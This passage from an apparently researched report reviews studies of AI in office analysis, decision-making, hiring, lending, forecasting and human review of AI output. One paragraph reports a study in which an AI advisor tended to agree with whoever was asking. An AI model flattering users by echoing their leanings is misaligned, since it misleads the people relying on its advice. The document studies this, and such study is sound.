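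*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on this kind of problem, though it is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, 758 consultants at the management consulting firm Boston Consulting Group worked with or without GPT-4. About half of them did 18 tasks in developing and selling a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced clearly better answers.

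The other 373 consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to recommend the brand with the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when it had both the spreadsheet and the interview notes.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Rating for coherence, out of 10 |
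|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and a guide to writing prompts | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Overall, consultants with GPT-4 were right 19 percentage points less often than those without it. The guide to writing prompts didn't improve accuracy and may have reduced it, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Graders who didn't know the correct answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones. A manager could therefore no longer use clumsy writing as a sign of careless thinking.

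Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the brand task because GPT-4 was bad at it. The 19-point difference therefore doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants, and today's models might well solve the same case. But AI can still misjudge what a set of figures can be used for, as the gross profit error in the 2026 benchmark shows. AI can help interpret data by suggesting explanations, but a person still has to check them against what the company knows.

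### What better models change

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested whether people do better work with better models. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part, most recruited through the research website Prolific. Merali randomly assigned each participant either no AI or one of 13 language models. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 if experienced colleagues in their field graded it at least 5 out of 7. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average.

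The data analysts' tasks were good tests of interpretation. In one, 14.2% of 1,000 visitors to a new checkout page became customers, compared with 12.5% of 1,000 for the old page. The difference of 1.7 percentage points could easily be chance, because its margin of error is about 3 points by the standard calculation. In another, an earlier analyst had concluded that assigning a sales partner to a client makes a sale much more likely. That conclusion could be wrong even if the calculation was correct, because the company may have assigned partners to the clients who were most likely to buy anyway. The third task was to find two correlations between inflation and economic growth using data from a long report.

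Merali reports that AI raised basic earnings per minute by 81.3% and that each year of progress in models reduced the time per task by 8%. Both figures need caution, since average time fell by only 143 seconds with AI, a change too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. Earnings per minute can rise without any change in average time. If two people each take 30 minutes for a $15 task, they both earn $0.50 a minute. If one then takes 50 minutes and the other 10, they earn $0.30 and $1.50 a minute, and their average rate is 80% higher. The 81.3% also appears to be measured from a low starting point of $0.69 a minute, the statistical model's estimate for one reference task. The group without AI averaged $0.98, and the unadjusted gain was 50%.

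Merali calculated the 8% by treating people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so the figure mixes the effect of having AI at all with the effect of having a newer model. Among AI users alone, those whose model was trained with ten times as much computing power took about 6% less time, or 9% less for data analysts, but neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

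Merali also separated "agentic" tasks, which needed several tools or external actions, from tasks that consisted of analysis and writing.

| Measure | Analysis and writing | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings per minute with AI, including bonuses | $1.58 | $0.34, not distinguishable from zero |
| Time saved per year of model progress | 10.7% | 4.8%, not distinguishable from zero |
| The same, after adjusting for participants' backgrounds | 10.4% | 9.6%, not distinguishable from zero |

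The earnings figures support Merali's conclusion that AI helped less with agentic tasks. The time figures don't support a difference in how fast the two kinds of task are improving, because that difference nearly disappears after the adjustment. The models could only exchange text with the participants and couldn't open a spreadsheet or run code, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can.

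On the analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7 for quality, and people with AI averaged about 4.3, however strong their model was. When Merali had the models answer alone, the grades rose with computing power, and the best models averaged over 6. People given the strongest models therefore handed in worse work than those models produced alone. Merali suggests that people can improve only on work slightly better than their own, but the experiment didn't test this. Some participants may instead have stopped once they thought the answer was good enough for the bonus.

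This is good evidence that strong models can choose a suitable method and interpret a result when the question is clear and the data are provided. Merali had already framed the questions when writing the tasks.

### Whether people without training can do analysts' work

If a model's answer can beat a professional's, an untrained person might be able to do an analyst's job by submitting it unchanged. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on a less tidy problem. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Everyone had 30 minutes and the same AI agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, for an exercise the company had used to hire data scientists.

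The exercise was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. As noted in the instructions, the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to invent a substitute and explain what the results could and couldn't show.

Without guidance, the agent usually made a circular model. For example, it might label employees as leavers if they had few meetings and worked short hours, and then use meetings and working hours to predict who would leave. Such a model only reproduces the agent's own rule, so it can predict the labels with over 90% accuracy without containing any information about who actually leaves.

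Ma and colleagues divided the participants by how they rated their own experience and skill in data science:

| Result | More expertise (8 people) | Less expertise (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example results | 2 | 6 |
| Built a model | 6 | 9 |
| Built a circular model | 4 | 7 |
| Average score for understanding their own analysis | 51% | 22% |

The less expert participants finished more of the exercise but understood less of what they had made. Two designers handed in complete analyses without realising that the data did not include what the model was supposed to predict. None of the 11 people who built circular models noticed the problem. Two participants had the AI review its own work, and it missed the problem too.

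Training helped less than one might expect. Only two people, both data scientists, noticed or deliberately avoided the circularity, and four of the six experts who built a model made the same mistake as the novices. One expert gave the work to several agents and ran out of time before reading the result. People who kept more decisions for themselves understood their analysis better but finished less of it. Those who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, but their results were no better than other people's.

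Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. Most found the mistakes visible in the text, such as a decision to leave out employees who had not adopted the software under study. Nobody noticed that the text described a negative relationship even though the correlation was −0.005, practically zero. People can evidently read an analysis carefully without comparing its claims with its numbers.

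The study had only 20 people and one exercise, which the researchers chose because agents got it wrong, so it can't establish how often this happens in offices. The company originally gave job applicants several days for the exercise, and the experts might have found more errors with more time. Nobody did the main exercise without AI, so the study can't show how much the agent added to what novices could do alone.

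Together with Merali's results, it suggests that people without statistical training can now get useful answers to clear questions when they have suitable data. They can also produce what looks like a full analysis of an unclear question, but would struggle to tell whether it is valid. Knowledge of the business matters too. The owner of the ten shops may never have heard of a circular model but would probably notice two shops missing from the file, which a data scientist who had never visited the shops might overlook.

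## Decisions: prediction, judgement and authority

An analysis can show that a shop loses money, but someone still has to decide whether to close it. In *The Ambiguous Labor Market Impact of Automating Prediction*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) divide decisions into parts because software can take over one part and leave the others to people. They argue that current AI mainly makes prediction cheaper and better. How this affects a claims handler or a manager depends on what else their decisions require.

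### The parts of a decision

Agrawal and his co-authors define prediction as using existing data to fill in missing information, so it doesn't have to be about the future. For example, an insurer makes a prediction when it estimates whether a claim that arrived last week is fraudulent.

Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters, and so what to do given a prediction. Authority is the right to act on the decision for the organisation. Agrawal and his co-authors refer more broadly to the ability to act, and they also count data collection as part of a decision. In an office, the ability to act depends mostly on authority, since anyone can type a letter refusing a claim but only some people are allowed to send it.

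Suppose an insurer receives a claim for $1,000. An investigation costs $40 and, to keep the example simple, always reveals fraud, in which case the insurer pays nothing. If p is the chance of fraud, an investigation is worthwhile when

p × $1,000 > $40

which means when p is above 4%. Now suppose the insurer also considers the delay and worry that an investigation causes the customer, and values this harm at $20. The total cost is then $60 and the line moves to 6%. If a model puts the chance of fraud at 5%, the insurer should investigate under the first rule and pay under the second, although the prediction is the same.

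| What the insurer assumes | Investigate above |
|---|---|
| An investigation costs $40 | 4% |
| It also does $20 of harm to every customer | 6% |
| It does $20 of harm to honest customers only | 5.9% |
| It costs $40, does no harm and finds only 80% of frauds | 5% |

The last row differs from the first because of the share of frauds that investigators find, which is a fact the insurer can estimate from past cases. The $20 is harder to classify. If it represents the loss of customers who leave after an investigation, the insurer can predict that too. But the insurer must use judgement to decide how much the distress of a customer who stays matters.

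Better prediction is useful only when it changes what somebody does. Suppose three of 100 insurance claims are fraudulent, each fraud loses the insurer $1,000, and each investigation costs $40. If the insurer can't tell the claims apart, investigating one saves only $30 on average, so it investigates none and loses $3,000. If a model picks out ten claims that include two of the frauds, investigating those ten costs $400 and saves $2,000. Agrawal and his co-authors list making new decisions worthwhile among the ways AI can affect work, and in this example it creates work for investigators.

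Prediction and judgement are harder to separate when a model is trained on past decisions. Suppose the insurer trains a model on which claims its handlers chose to investigate, rather than on which proved fraudulent. The model then predicts what a handler would do. It reproduces the handlers' judgement along with their predictions, including any unfair suspicion of customers from one neighbourhood, and nobody has to write down or defend a threshold for investigation, such as 6%.

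### The argument for letting software decide

If a model predicts fraud better than a claims handler, it may seem wasteful to have the handler decide. The argument for letting the software decide has four premises:

1. The software predicts at least as well as the person.
2. The organisation can state the value of each outcome in advance.
3. New cases resemble the ones the software learned from.
4. Someone remains answerable for the decisions.

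The first premise is weaker than it looks because it compares the software with a person working alone. In many offices, the alternative is a person who sees the software's prediction and can overrule it. If that person corrects a few of the software's mistakes and changes nothing else, the two together will do better than the software alone. The argument therefore needs evidence that software alone decides at least as well as a person using it.

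Agrawal and his co-authors make a point close to the second premise when they write that a whole decision can be automated only if someone can specify the action for every possible prediction. The rule "Investigate above 6%" does this for the $1,000 claim. In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) reserve the word "judgement" for cases where nobody can write down the objective in this way. By that narrower definition, the insurer finished exercising judgement when it chose the 6% line, at least until it wants to change the line.

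The fourth premise is easy to meet on paper. The manager who sets the 6% rule is answerable for every claim it covers, but that does little for a wrongly refused customer unless someone also has the authority to reverse the refusal and change the rule. A handler who must sign whatever the model recommends can do neither, so putting her name on the letter doesn't satisfy the premise.

Hiring and lending are good tests of the argument because organisations make these decisions thousands of times and eventually learn the outcomes of many of them.

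### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted good performance among earlier workers. Hiring managers saw the rating but still decided whom to hire. The data cover nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after testing began.

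Locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare similar workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. This is valuable in jobs where the median worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and his co-authors then examined what happened when managers overruled the test. They counted an override whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired, and calculated

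override rate = overrides made ÷ most overrides possible

Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each has chosen a yellow applicant over the two remaining greens, which counts as two overrides. Hiring both yellows would have produced the maximum of six, so the override rate is two out of six, or 33%. The average in the study was 22%.

When a manager's override rate was one standard deviation higher, the workers that manager hired stayed in the job for about 6% less time. If managers had overruled the test only because of something it can't measure, such as an impressive interview, more overrides should have led to better workers. Some applicants whom managers had passed over were hired a month or more later, which allowed a more direct comparison. Applicants rated green who were passed over for one rated red stayed roughly 14% longer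 than the red applicant did. In the quarter of hires with output data, more overrides were not associated with higher output, so these data don't suggest that managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers.

The study's main weakness is that its data don't record job offers, so when a green applicant turned a job down, the manager appears to have overruled the test. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing managers at the same location with similar applicants. The study shows that managers often overruled the test for bad reasons, but not that following it every time would be best, because no firm randomly took away the right to overrule it. These managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

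### AI that interviews and recruiters who decide

Software can also collect the information for a hiring decision without making the prediction. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested this with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, who applied through the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions. The firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI that could hold a spoken conversation, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the applicant's test results and made the decision.

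Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a person. The share of all applicants who started work was 18% higher with the AI, and the share who stayed at least a month was 17% higher. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. These results suggest that recruiters didn't make more offers simply by lowering their standards. The most likely explanation is that the AI collected better information, since it covered more of the required topics on average and interviewed more consistently. Another possibility is that recruiters are stricter with people they have interviewed themselves.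 The experiment can't rule this out, because each recruiter in the human group reviewed only their own interviews.

When AI conducted the interview, recruiters gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, they also took about twice as long to review these interviews, which offsets some of the labour saved. Technical problems affected 7% of the AI interviews, and 5% of applicants ended theirs because they didn't want to talk to an AI. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. After the experiment ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the firm.

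The result is good evidence for letting AI conduct a structured first interview, but not for letting it hire. It also applies only to AI interviews that replace human ones. *Better Together* (2025) instead reports an experiment in which all 4,323 applicants for four jobs were invited to an additional AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. In a second experiment, where the interview took 30 to 40 minutes, only about a quarter of applicants completed it. A company that adds such an interview may lose most of its applicants before making any decision about them.

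### Lending, with and without people

Lending provides the strongest evidence that software can decide better than people. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) studied 140,000 car loan applications randomly assigned to an algorithm or to human underwriters, who approve loans and set their terms. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often. The later journal version reports that people did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. This weakens the case for the common plan of giving software the easy cases and people the hard ones, at least when the hard cases involve weighing many figures.

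That experiment compared the algorithm with human underwriting, whereas *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines what people add to a model's recommendations. From 2021 to mid-2023, a lender in Zhejiang, China, let AI alone decide on small-business loans. When regulators capped interest rates, the lender could no longer charge more for riskier loans, and the AI rejected so many applicants that the lender's growth suffered. The lender then hired loan officers, who read the AI's recommendation, talked to the applicant for about half an hour and made the final decision.

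For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the lender's profit with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers' decisions raised profit in 52% of cases but, on average, reduced it by about 0.5% of the money lent. Officers did better when they used information that is hard to turn into data, such as a borrower's explanation of a lawsuit. They did worse when they had a personal connection with the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working in the half hour before dinner.

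The 0.5% is a rough estimate. ABFER's *Discussion*, a set of conference slides about the study, points out that nobody observed what would have happened if the lender had followed the AI. The estimate assumes that a borrower would have been just as likely to default on a loan of a different size, length or interest rate. It also leaves out the applicants whom officers turned down, so it doesn't count the losses officers avoided by spotting bad risks. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved, so following its advice would probably have made the business much smaller. Whether growth was worth a slightly lower return depends on the lender's aims.

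People improve on an algorithm's decisions more when they overrule it rarely and for a specific reason. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment on loan evaluations. Evaluators received recommendations from a highly accurate algorithm, and some also saw the main factors behind each recommendation. Seeing the factors did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it made their disagreements more likely to be correct, especially when the factors contradicted one another. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm did better than either alone, rejecting fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse.

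*Second Opinions*, a study of loan pricing, also found that human reviewers had information the AI lacked. Their changes to interest rates helped predict default even after accounting for the AI's prediction. An AI's better predictions on average are therefore not enough to justify removing people, though the hiring study shows that letting people overrule the software without limit can do harm.

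### Unusual times and disputed values

A model can predict well for years and then fail when conditions change. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) compared automated and human decisions on American car loans before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Lenders hadn't assigned applications to automated or human review at random, but many automated more of their decisions above certain credit scores. Khoei therefore compared otherwise similar borrowers just above and just below those scores.

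Before the pandemic, the two methods had similar default rates in this group. Afterwards, defaults on automated loans rose relative to those on loans people approved. Human underwriters responded to the pandemic by making smaller and shorter loans. Khoei also argues that they anticipated layoffs and gave less weight to credit scores that had risen only because lenders were letting borrowers postpone payments. Lenders also charged more for automated loans, which may account for some of the additional defaults.

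The lenders that used both methods moved only slightly more applications to people, because their underwriters had no time to spare and hiring was slow. A company that keeps people in reserve for unusual times needs to give them enough ordinary cases to stay in practice. It could also tighten the software's rules when the news turns bad. Someone with the authority to change the rules still has to notice that the old data no longer apply.

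People can disagree about values even when the model works and the outcome is measured in money. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform. The platform's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, so women paid high prices for their risk and Black borrowers paid low ones. Adding gender and race to the model would correct both errors, but lenders leave them out to comply with fair lending laws. One idea of fairness requires prices that reflect each group's actual risk, and another requires the lender to ignore group membership. Researchers can use more repayment data to measure how far the two ideas conflict, but not to decide which matters more.

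Leaving the decision to a person doesn't guarantee that anyone will consider whether the AI's advice is fair. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions. They were more likely to overrule the AI's profit-maximising advice when an explanation revealed that it penalised women or people who weren't White. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

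Lu argues that banks should define who has the authority to decide, set rules for overriding the algorithm, and regularly review how overrides affect wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. Under a similar arrangement, software would settle most of the $1,000 claims by a published line such as 6%. Handlers could overrule it for a short list of reasons and would have to record which ones applied. The insurer would also assign someone to reconsider the line and to stop the software when claims began to look unfamiliar. This arrangement fits the evidence from hiring and lending, although none of these studies tested it on insurance claims.

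### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

Managers also make decisions that come up only once, such as whether to enter a new market. They have no large set of similar cases to learn from, the results can take years, and nobody finds out how the rejected option would have turned out. Researchers have therefore mostly tested AI on the parts of these decisions they can measure, such as a forecast or a written plan.

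In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed about 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chip maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half then discussed the question with other participants and half consulted ChatGPT. Everyone could then revise their forecast. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious and more accurate.

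The researchers suggest several explanations. ChatGPT may have extrapolated from the past rise in the share price, and its confident, detailed answers may have led people to trust it too much. People in a group may also make one another more cautious. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the two groups differed in all these ways at once.

The finding about confidence is more useful than the one about accuracy. Everyone forecast the same share, so optimism's effect on accuracy depended heavily on how Nvidia's price moved. If it had risen sharply, the ChatGPT users' forecasts might have been more accurate. Share prices are also notoriously hard to predict, and forecasting one is quite different from deciding whether to open a factory.

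In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave AI advice to 1,500 people facing a range of choices. The AI tended to agree with whoever was asking, yet its advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. This doesn't show that the advice was accurate, but it makes it hard to argue that chatbots simply tell managers to do more of what they already wanted.

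### An AI system built for strategy

*Beyond Black Boxes* reports a larger experiment, run in December 2024, with a task closer to a manager's work. The 976 participants, recruited through Prolific, were managers in the United States and Britain with an average of four years' management experience. They had to propose a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each wrote a plan of at least 250 words and estimated its chance of success.

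The researchers randomly assigned them to revise the plan alone, with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, or with Aristotle, a system designed to help people set out and question the reasoning behind a strategy. The tested version of Aristotle only chose which of two specialised assistants, both running GPT-4o, should answer each message, although the paper describes the system as agentic. Two experts then rated every plan without knowing who had used AI.

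| Change compared with revising alone | GPT-4o chat | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's estimate of the chance of success | 1.7 points higher (borderline) | 3.3 points higher |
| Manager's confidence in the plan, out of 7 | 0.21 higher | 0.23 higher |
| Experts' rating of quality, out of 5 | 0.26 higher | No detectable change |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | 6.2 points higher | No detectable change |

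Ordinary chat improved the plans a little, while the purpose-built system mainly raised managers' opinions of their plans. The managers were already optimistic before any of them used AI, giving their plans a 63% chance of success on average. Those who revised alone also raised their estimates by about 5 points.

Aristotle's effects varied with participants' backgrounds. Among the 184 people with at least ten years of management experience, it raised the experts' rating of plan quality by 0.42 points. It also raised these managers' confidence in their plans by 0.39 points, more than in the full sample. The paper describes this as an improvement without inflated confidence, but it is fairer to say that quality and confidence rose together. Aristotle raised the 113 PhD holders' own estimates of success by 8.4 points without a detectable improvement in quality. Nearly two thirds of the PhD holders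 with Aristotle sent it only one message, and they were more likely than other users to ask it to do the whole task.

The results for these smaller groups are suggestive at best. The 184 experienced managers were divided among three conditions, and the researchers tested eight outcomes for each group, so a few differences of this size could arise by chance. The researchers also deliberately made the test hard for Aristotle by using a simple problem and only three of its ten components. Most importantly, the experts rated only how good the plans sounded to them, and nobody built the start-ups to see whether they would succeed.

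Fewer studies follow real businesses. Jabarian and Henkel cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues (2025) in which AI business advice had uneven effects on entrepreneurs' revenues and profits.

### From a good forecast to a good decision

AI forecasting has improved a lot since those experiments. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between forecasting bots and people with strong records. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares their forecasts on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters finished only 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 contest, but was about 20 points a year before that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about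 a separate test against superforecasters, people with exceptional results in earlier contests.

These results are good evidence that AI can forecast business events. They are compatible with the Nvidia experiment because it studied managers using a chatbot, while these results come from bots competing in a contest.

One difference is that contest organisers write questions with a fixed date and a clear test of the answer, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a given quarter. A manager usually starts with a question like "Should we cut our prices?" and has to turn it into questions with clear answers. Many of these concern the effect of the manager's own choice. A forecast that a company will sell 10,000 office chairs next year assumes a particular price, and doesn't show how many the company would sell if it charged 10% less.

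The software differs too. Successful forecasting bots typically combine several predictions of the same event, and their makers test them on earlier questions. A manager who asks a chatbot once for a forecast gets neither benefit, even if the underlying model is the same.

After getting an answer, the manager still has to use it. A bot's forecast goes straight into the contest, but a manager can ignore a forecast, remember only the encouraging part or become more certain than it justifies. The executives who consulted ChatGPT became more confident, and so did the managers who used Aristotle.

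Even with a perfect estimate of the odds, someone still has to judge whether the risk is worth taking. Suppose a new product has a 70% chance of earning €500,000 and a 30% chance of losing €1 million. On average it earns €50,000. A large company that launches many products might reasonably go ahead, while a small one that accepts the same forecast might reasonably refuse because losing €1 million would bankrupt it.

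Companies can probably gain most where they already make regular forecasts that they can check later, such as next month's orders or a supplier's delivery date. They can compare the software's record with their own and decide in advance what to do at each level of risk. For a single large decision, a manager could still ask a good forecasting system about the parts that have clear answers. No study described here has tested whether managers who do this with the latest systems make better decisions.

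### Negotiating, setting goals and winning agreement

There is little direct evidence on how AI affects much of a manager's work. Participants in the strategy experiment wrote their plans alone. They didn't have to bargain with restaurants over price, choose between reducing waste and making a profit when the two conflicted, or persuade a sceptical finance director to fund the plan.

Work such as negotiating, setting goals and winning agreement is hard to test in a fair experiment. The result of a negotiation depends on the other side, who may also be using AI. A goal can't be scored against a correct answer, because setting one means deciding what counts as success. Agreement can take months to win, and colleagues who agree in a meeting may not act on it afterwards.

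The closest evidence concerns short conversations with strangers. Jabarian and Henkel cite one study in which AI was less effective than people at collecting debts by telephone, and another in which it changed people's beliefs in conspiracy theories. Neither study involved colleagues who would have to work together afterwards. AI can draft a negotiating position or list the likely objections to a budget, but it is still largely unknown whether managers who use such drafts get better terms or more willing colleagues.

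## What human checking costs and what it catches

Many offices use AI expecting that a person will review its output and catch mistakes before anyone uses it. This checking takes time, which reduces the savings from the software, and it works only if the reviewer notices the mistakes and is willing to correct them.

### Three forms of checking

An office can have people review every output, a random sample, or only the outputs the software flags as doubtful. Suppose AI software reads 1,000 invoices a week, gets 20 wrong, and flags 60 as doubtful, including 14 of the wrong ones. A clerk needs two minutes to compare each invoice with its record.

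| Form of checking | Invoices reviewed | Clerk's time | Wrong invoices the clerk sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output | 1,000 | 33 hours | 20 |
| A sample of one in 20 | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 on average |
| Flagged outputs only | 60 | 2 hours | 14 |

Flagging seems to be the best value, but it misses the six wrong invoices that the AI was confident about. Checking a sample corrects very few invoices, but it can show how many errors flagging misses, so the two methods work well together.

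Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, used a language model to settle reference answers from the written plans of clinical trials and rate its confidence in each one. Experts reviewed the 40 answers with the lowest ratings and confirmed 35, then reviewed 24 others chosen at random and confirmed them all. That is reassuring, but the random sample is small. Even if 12% of the remaining answers were wrong, a sample of 24 would contain no errors about one time in 20.

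A review that happens after the output has been used may prevent the next mistake, but not the one already made. If a doctor reads an AI's prescription the day after the patient received it, then by the definition above nobody checked that prescription, although the company could truthfully say that a doctor reviews all of them.

### When assistance saves time

AI assistance saves time when

time to instruct + time to check + error rate × time to repair < time to do the work by hand

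Take two letters to suppliers, each of which a clerk could write in ten minutes:

| | Routine reply | Reply about a disputed contract |
|---|---|---|
| Time to instruct | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Time to check | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Error rate | 10% | 30% |
| Time to repair an error | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Average total | 4.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes |

AI saves 5.5 minutes on the first letter but adds 1.6 minutes to the second. Correcting the AI's work can take longer than writing the letter by hand, because the clerk first has to work out what the AI did.

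A more accurate model might not help enough with the second letter. If its error rate fell to 20%, the letter would still take an average of 10.4 minutes. Halving the checking time, for example by having the AI mark the contract clause that each sentence relies on, would bring the average down to 8.6 minutes.

Babaeipour and colleagues had 13 clinical trial coordinators copy details from long trial plans into spreadsheets. Each coordinator filled in one spreadsheet from scratch and corrected an AI's draft of another. The median time was 150 minutes by hand and 90 minutes with the draft. The coordinators reported their own times, and the researchers work for the company that makes the AI system.

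The study also gives a rough idea of what the coordinators' corrections added. An AI model scored all the spreadsheets out of 100 against very detailed reference answers.

| Type of information | AI draft alone | Draft corrected by a coordinator | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful side effects | 78.0 | 76.3 | 45.5 |
| General information | 76.1 | 80.1 | 74.2 |
| Who can take part | 77.6 | 94.3 | 97.0 |
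| Treatments | 68.6 | 67.3 | 55.5 |
| Requirements for trial sites | 46.2 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Schedule of visits | 71.3 | 68.6 | 66.0 |

The first column is an average over nearly all the trial plans, while the others come from only 5 to 11 tasks each, so small differences mean little. The corrected drafts were clearly better than the AI's uncorrected drafts in only one of the six categories. The drafts helped the coordinators, who often left difficult fields blank when working by hand. But they seem to have left most of the AI's omissions and errors in place, and they may have saved some of the time by not checking.

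### Whether a person makes the process safe

The "human in the loop" that companies often cite as the reason a process is safe can prevent a mistake only if they have the information to recognise it, enough time to look and the authority to stop the process. A clerk who compares only the total on an invoice, for example, can't tell that the bank account is wrong. Even people who have all three may accept bad advice from the system or reject good advice.

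*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were right and between 20% and 45% when they were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. So even a specialist who can see the image may not reliably catch wrong suggestions.

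Better software can make the problem worse. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua that the same paper describes, recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Suppose an AI makes errors in 10% of cases and a person catches 80% of them, so 2% of cases end up wrong. If a new model makes errors in only 2% of cases, but the person relaxes and catches only 20% of them, 1.6% of cases still end up wrong, so cutting the model's errors by four-fifths cuts the final errors by only a fifth. People who rarely do the work themselves may also lose the skills they need to check it.

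The opposite mistake is to reject good advice, as many of the managers in the hiring study did. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether people do this partly because of how relying on AI looks to others. He hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to identify the objects in 50 blurred images. For each image, they chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, and that an HR specialist's evaluation would affect who got more work at double the pay. The specialist saw every freelancer's accuracy and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of them, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

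| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The workers whose switching was visible didn't become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Their results were about the same as if they had rejected more of its suggestions at random. They behaved this way even though they knew the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their good record made no difference.

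Their fear was reasonable. When Almog asked returning workers to rate one another, they marked one another down slightly more for switching to the AI's answer three more times than for giving one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on accuracy.

Labelling blurred images is simpler than most office work, and the job lasted only about half an hour. But the result suggests that if an office tries to catch careless checking by recording how often each employee accepts the AI's suggestions, employees may reject good suggestions to look independent.

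### When people and AI do worse together

On average, the workers in both of Almog's groups would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined how common this is. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare such different experiments, they used a standard measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

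g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation is how widely individual scores typically spread. Compared with people alone, the pairs did better (g = 0.64). Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, they did worse (g = −0.23). If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a loss of 2.3 points.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

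| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

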